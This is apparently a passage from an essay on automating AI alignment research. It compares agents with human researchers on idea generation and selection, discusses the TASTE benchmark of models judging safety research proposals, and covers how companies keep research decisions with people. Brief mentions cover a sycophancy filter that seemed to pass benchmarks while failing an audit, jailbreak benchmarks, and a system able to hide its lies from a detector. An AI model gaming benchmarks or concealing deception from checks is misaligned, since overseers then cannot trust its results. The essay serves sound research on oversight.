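The filter appeared to succeed on the sycophancy benchmarks, but the audit indicated the opposite. For power seeking, only the audit showed a benefit. The agents can evidently generate less obvious methods if something rejects their usual ones, but two runs are too few to establish whether those methods tend to be better.

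### Why directions helped in only one experiment

Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 when the agents shared one idea. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not tend to score higher.

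This appears to contradict Wen and colleagues, whose starting directions raised PGR by about 0.3. In both experiments, agents left alone tended to converge on a few approaches, but preventing this helped only in the weak-to-strong experiment.

The literature survey may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents all began with recipes from four areas of research, so even those without a human idea had many places to start. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because every team had read the same human literature. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the team with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and the team without it closed 20.7%. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had code for several known methods but no comparable survey, so a hint about where to look may have helped them more.

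The directions also differed in how specific they were. Wen and colleagues gave each agent only a general area. Chen and colleagues gave a team a complete method, which it had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. In the preliminary weak-to-strong tests, specific ideas had already worked worse than vague ones, although Claude had written those ideas.

The problems also differ in how much settling early on a known method limits progress. Known methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered less than a quarter of the performance gap, so a team that settled early on self-training had probably stopped too soon. For several of the ten failures, an approach in the literature could be improved a lot, so converging on it did little harm.

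Wen and colleagues compared one team that had directions with one that had none. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same set-up, the results sometimes varied more than the differences they were trying to measure. A gap as large as 0.3 is less likely to be luck alone, but a single pair of teams can't rule that out. A useful next experiment would take away the survey, give some of Chen and colleagues' teams vague directions, and repeat each set-up several times.

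### More selection than generation

Suppose a person and an agent are equally good at generating hypotheses, and each has a 2% chance of writing an excellent method on any attempt. Five ideas from the person have a 10% chance of including an excellent one, while 150 independent attempts by the agent have a 95% chance. A reliable score would pick out the excellent method, so the agent would usually win even though its ideas were no better on average.

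The timing suggests that the agents' first ideas were no better than the best human ones, and that the agents won by testing and revising those first ideas. On six of the seven failures in the table, they needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to beat the best human idea. A typical team made about 150 attempts in at most 48 hours, so each of its five agents took no more than about an hour and a half per attempt. The team would have finished its first five or so methods, about as many as people had contributed, well before it beat the best human one. On social bias, where every human idea scored 0, the agents took 6.7 hours to score above 0.

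Revision includes some generation, such as the true-and-false pairs in the deception method. But the 28 researchers might also have thought of improvements if they had seen their scores. Testing whether the agents revise their ideas better than people do would require giving both the same number of scored attempts.

The people who designed the scores also deserve some of the credit. When Chen and colleagues had three teams each optimise a different jailbreak benchmark, every team improved on its own, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. The methods in the main experiment carried over to new tests partly because people had chosen several different benchmarks and a formula that required progress on all of them.

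Most of the agents' lead over people probably came from scoring methods repeatedly and selecting the best. The agents generated the specific methods, but the broad approaches usually came from the literature or the starting directions. A score alone was not enough, since the agents in InnovationEval also had one and made little progress without knowing the method they had to match.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. These experiments support this when attempts are quick and the score is trustworthy. But if each method took two weeks to test instead of 30 minutes, five agents working in parallel would need more than a year for 150 attempts. They would have to generate better ideas at the start, or get better at choosing which ones to test.

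## Automated alignment research where no score exists

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat people mainly by scoring many methods and keeping the best. For much alignment research, nobody has a program that can do this scoring, so someone has to read the ideas and judge which deserve months of work.

### Why the number is missing

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, while reasonable experts may disagree about whether work on a fuzzy task is good.

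They argue that alignment involves more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. A team that wants a model to write better code can train it, run coding tests and adjust the training. But a team can't safely test directly whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. It has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful model.

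The scores in Anthropic's experiments were substitutes too. The agents never had to answer the fuzzy question of whether a high PGR on small models predicts how well people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves.

Combining results also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate a new model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper's test would miss a dangerous model half of the time, and the tests are independent, all ten would miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and every test would miss the model in that case, all ten would miss it about 10% of the time. No benchmark measures the chance that the theory is wrong, so someone has to estimate it.

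### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people only have to align a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve every alignment problem themselves. People would then check the system's work, which Leike thought feasible because "evaluation is easier than generation" in many fields, including alignment research. He made the same argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours and in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. On this plan, people could still select among research ideas even if machines generated many of them.

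Leike left open how much easier evaluation is than generation when the evaluator has no feedback from the real world. His example was reviewing code without being allowed to run it. Choosing among research proposals is much the same, because nobody has run the experiments yet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called that question "basically the key question for solving alignment". Carlsmith treats evaluation as a central difficulty, especially for conceptual research, which relies mostly on argument, whereas empirical research gets feedback from experiments. He therefore expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate, and hopes that it will later help with the conceptual problems. He thinks the plan has a real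 chance of working but could fail in many ways.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful, arguing that companies can ultimately check capabilities work against something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment work has to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and some failures may be permanent. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

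Bowkis and colleagues argue that human checking could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. Other sciences correct bad judgements by trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. But a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe might release it before anyone finds the error.

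This argument is about agents that mostly don't exist yet, and Leike's claim could also be true, because judging research may be easier than producing it but still too unreliable to depend on. Human researchers face the same problem. If nobody can recognise a good alignment idea, even a brilliant researcher will struggle to convince anyone to act on one. How often people and models recognise good ideas is partly an empirical question, which one recent benchmark addresses.

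### Ten researchers and 135 research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated them. One question was what research would help a team whose defences against hidden instructions scored well on tests but failed against new attacks after release.

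The team kept 45 questions, including some of its own, and had Opus 4.6 write 80 short research proposals for each. Over several rounds, language models narrowed these to three per question, partly by favouring those that resembled the human originals, and polished the ones they kept. The researchers saw the resulting 135 proposals.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the research proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

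| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed about as often as expected by chance. Discussion did not help overall, but agreement was higher among people who were still confident afterwards. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so the conversations may have added something. But the 59% and 68% figures each come from about 60 or 70 comparisons, too few to be sure that they differ, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20.

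Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements between the researchers by main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the text, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, and an experiment might settle the differing expectations, but neither would settle how much novelty should count.

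This counts against Leike's principle but doesn't refute it, because the researchers were judging plans, and finished research gives a reviewer more evidence. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, human and machine reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' finished papers.

### How the expert score was made

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of research proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion, and used that researcher's preference as the right answer. They also compared proposals written for different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals.

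To estimate how well an expert would do, they drew a score for each research proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the researcher who set the answer. The higher-scored proposal matched the answer in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

The 77% therefore measures expert accuracy on the comparisons that people find easiest. An expert who had to choose between any two of the 135 would probably do worse. The right answers also depend heavily on one person, who set 38 of the 92. Four research proposals appear in ten pairs each, and expert accuracy falls to about 70% on the other 52 pairs.

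### Nineteen models and a lot of noise

The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Fable 5), and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 people answered by tossing coins, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is nearly the models' range.

The order of the models on this benchmark therefore means very little. In the main test, each model had to predict the score of one particular researcher. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, scored 51%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 52%. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell to 46%.

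Fable 5 may have some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on pairs written for different questions when it could see those questions. Without the four most frequent research proposals, it still scored 62%. But these results all come from the same small dataset, and the best of 19 models could look good by chance.

The average model scored about 52%, which is good evidence that most models did worse than the experts. The evidence that Fable 5 did worse is weaker, because it scored 62% on the 52 less repetitive pairs and the experts scored 70%, a gap that could easily be chance.

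Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison in *TASTE* was unfair because the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other before settling on a score. One reader also calculated that each researcher had spent only about ten minutes on a research proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other.

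### The pull of the question

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two research proposals, the probability that the worst-affected model gave to each one changed by an average of 25 percentage points. Some of this was inconsistency unrelated to order, because a few models' answers changed about as much when they saw the same order again. The scores average over both orders, but the models that changed most still tended to score lower. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for 14 models, gives credit for an answer only if it is right in both orders.

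Models also gave too much weight to the question at the top of the page. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough, so judges should assess the quality of the research. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the researchers on only 31% of pairs, compared with 47% with the question hidden. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. According to their written reasons, the models based 42% of their decisions on such pairs on how well the text answered the question, compared with 5% when the two questions differed.

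There are only 18 of these pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the direction makes sense, because the most direct answer to a question is often the most obvious one. One researcher marked down a research proposal for "just executing the prompt", and a model that gives higher scores to closer fits will tend to score that kind of proposal highly.

The models' choices may understate how well they can judge research proposals. Baig and colleagues separately asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences, which followed their ratings of importance. A model that picked the proposal it rated more novel would probably have agreed with the researchers more often, although that rule might fail with another panel. The models that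 Schopf and Färber tested also gave better reasons than verdicts.

### Sixteen research proposals, four rounds

If an agent writes 16 research proposals and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament, a judge that is right 60% of the time will usually fail to pick the best one. The best proposal has to win four rounds. If it wins each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it wins the tournament with probability *p*⁴, which is about 13% when *p* is 0.6. With 256 proposals it has to win eight rounds, and the probability falls to about 2%.

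| Chance of winning each round | Best of 16 survives | Best of 256 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (Fable 5) | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.77 (expert estimate) | 35% | 12% |

Fable 5's accuracy doubles the chance of keeping the best of 16 candidates, but only to one in eight. Even a selector with expert accuracy would usually eliminate the best candidate.

The real odds may be worse, because both figures come from pairs with a clear gap in quality, while the last rounds of a tournament are likely to match good research proposals against each other. If the expert rate held for two rounds and then fell to 0.55, the best proposal would survive only 18% of the time. Repeating each match several times would remove random errors, but not a consistent preference for the wrong thing, such as a close fit with the question.

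The harm from missing the best research proposal depends on how much the proposals differ in quality. If most are decent, a weak judge does little harm, since the proposal it picks may be nearly as good as the best. But if only one in 16 would produce useful results and each of the others would waste four months, the weak judge's pick wastes that time about 87% of the time.

### Newer models and their own experiments

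The newest model tested in TASTE dates from July 2026. In October, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, on seven recent papers about language models. The agents received no research direction and no score to raise, though the subject was not alignment. Each read a paper and its code, suggested five small experiments, predicted their results and ranked them. Another agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked lowest.

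Three language models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those to also go beyond the paper in a way that was not obvious. The four larger models averaged about three sound, valuable and new experiments out of every five.

The agents were less good at picking among the experiments they proposed. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The difference was three percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 points worse to 15 points better. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the whole list in roughly the order they had written it. Their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

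This is consistent with agents that generate hypotheses well but select among them poorly. That reading is tentative, because models did all the judging, nobody gave the task to human researchers, and the agents knew that every experiment would run whatever they chose. An agent might rank more carefully if it could run only one experiment. By contrast, on tasks with a score to aim for, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 used its experiments more efficiently than experts did.

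### Who chooses the research at AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents now put in 3.1 working days for every working day of its human researchers. But the company says people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. OpenAI calls what it has built a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

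OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share is weak evidence about influence, because a research decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. It is more telling that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

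Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up engineering while people keep control of model research. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the outside evaluator METR that covered four leading AI companies in early 2026 and found no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents.

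None of this shows that agents would choose badly, since a company might keep the decision with humans out of caution. But a person who picks from a shortlist written by an agent may not be directing the research, because they can do no better than the agent's best idea. This is van Fraassen's bad lot problem again.

### Four ways to divide the work

The sensible division of labour depends on which of the two skills the agents have.

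| What agents can do | What agents should do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Generate well, select badly | Write many research proposals and run the chosen studies | Choose among the research proposals |
| Select well, generate badly | Screen and rank ideas | Supply the ideas |
| Both well | Write, choose and run the studies | Set the aims and check samples, including rejected ideas |
| Neither well | Write code and run experiments | Supply the ideas and choose among them |

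For alignment research without a score, current evidence leans towards the top row. In TASTE, 14% of the researchers' ratings were a 4 or a 5, where a 4 meant the work of a research fellow on a good day. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two machine-written research proposals in the real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a machine had written either.

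The evidence for good generation is still weak. People had picked those two from 40, and the research proposals in TASTE were selected from a much larger number. Nobody has carried out the proposed studies either, and in Si and colleagues' experiment, machine ideas looked much less promising once people tried them. If the same happened here, the bottom row would be closer to the truth.

The top row also assumes that people select well, but the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only when they were confident and had talked. Each research proposal also took about 40 minutes of expert time, counting all four raters. At that rate, the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues' agent wrote on a single topic would take about 2,700 hours, more than a year of one person's work. A laboratory would have to let a model cut the list first, so the weak judge would act at the start of the tournament,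 when the most good ideas could be lost.

When ideas can be tested in small trials, running the trials may be cheaper than ranking the ideas. In Kanke's study, a single agent's five experiments cost about $15, including the agent's work in designing them. A laboratory could try a hundred such ideas for about $300 and let people read the results instead of the plans. However, many alignment questions can't be tested in 45 minutes. And if a trial shows that a lie detector works on a small model, someone still has to judge whether that is evidence that it would work on a system capable of hiding its lies.
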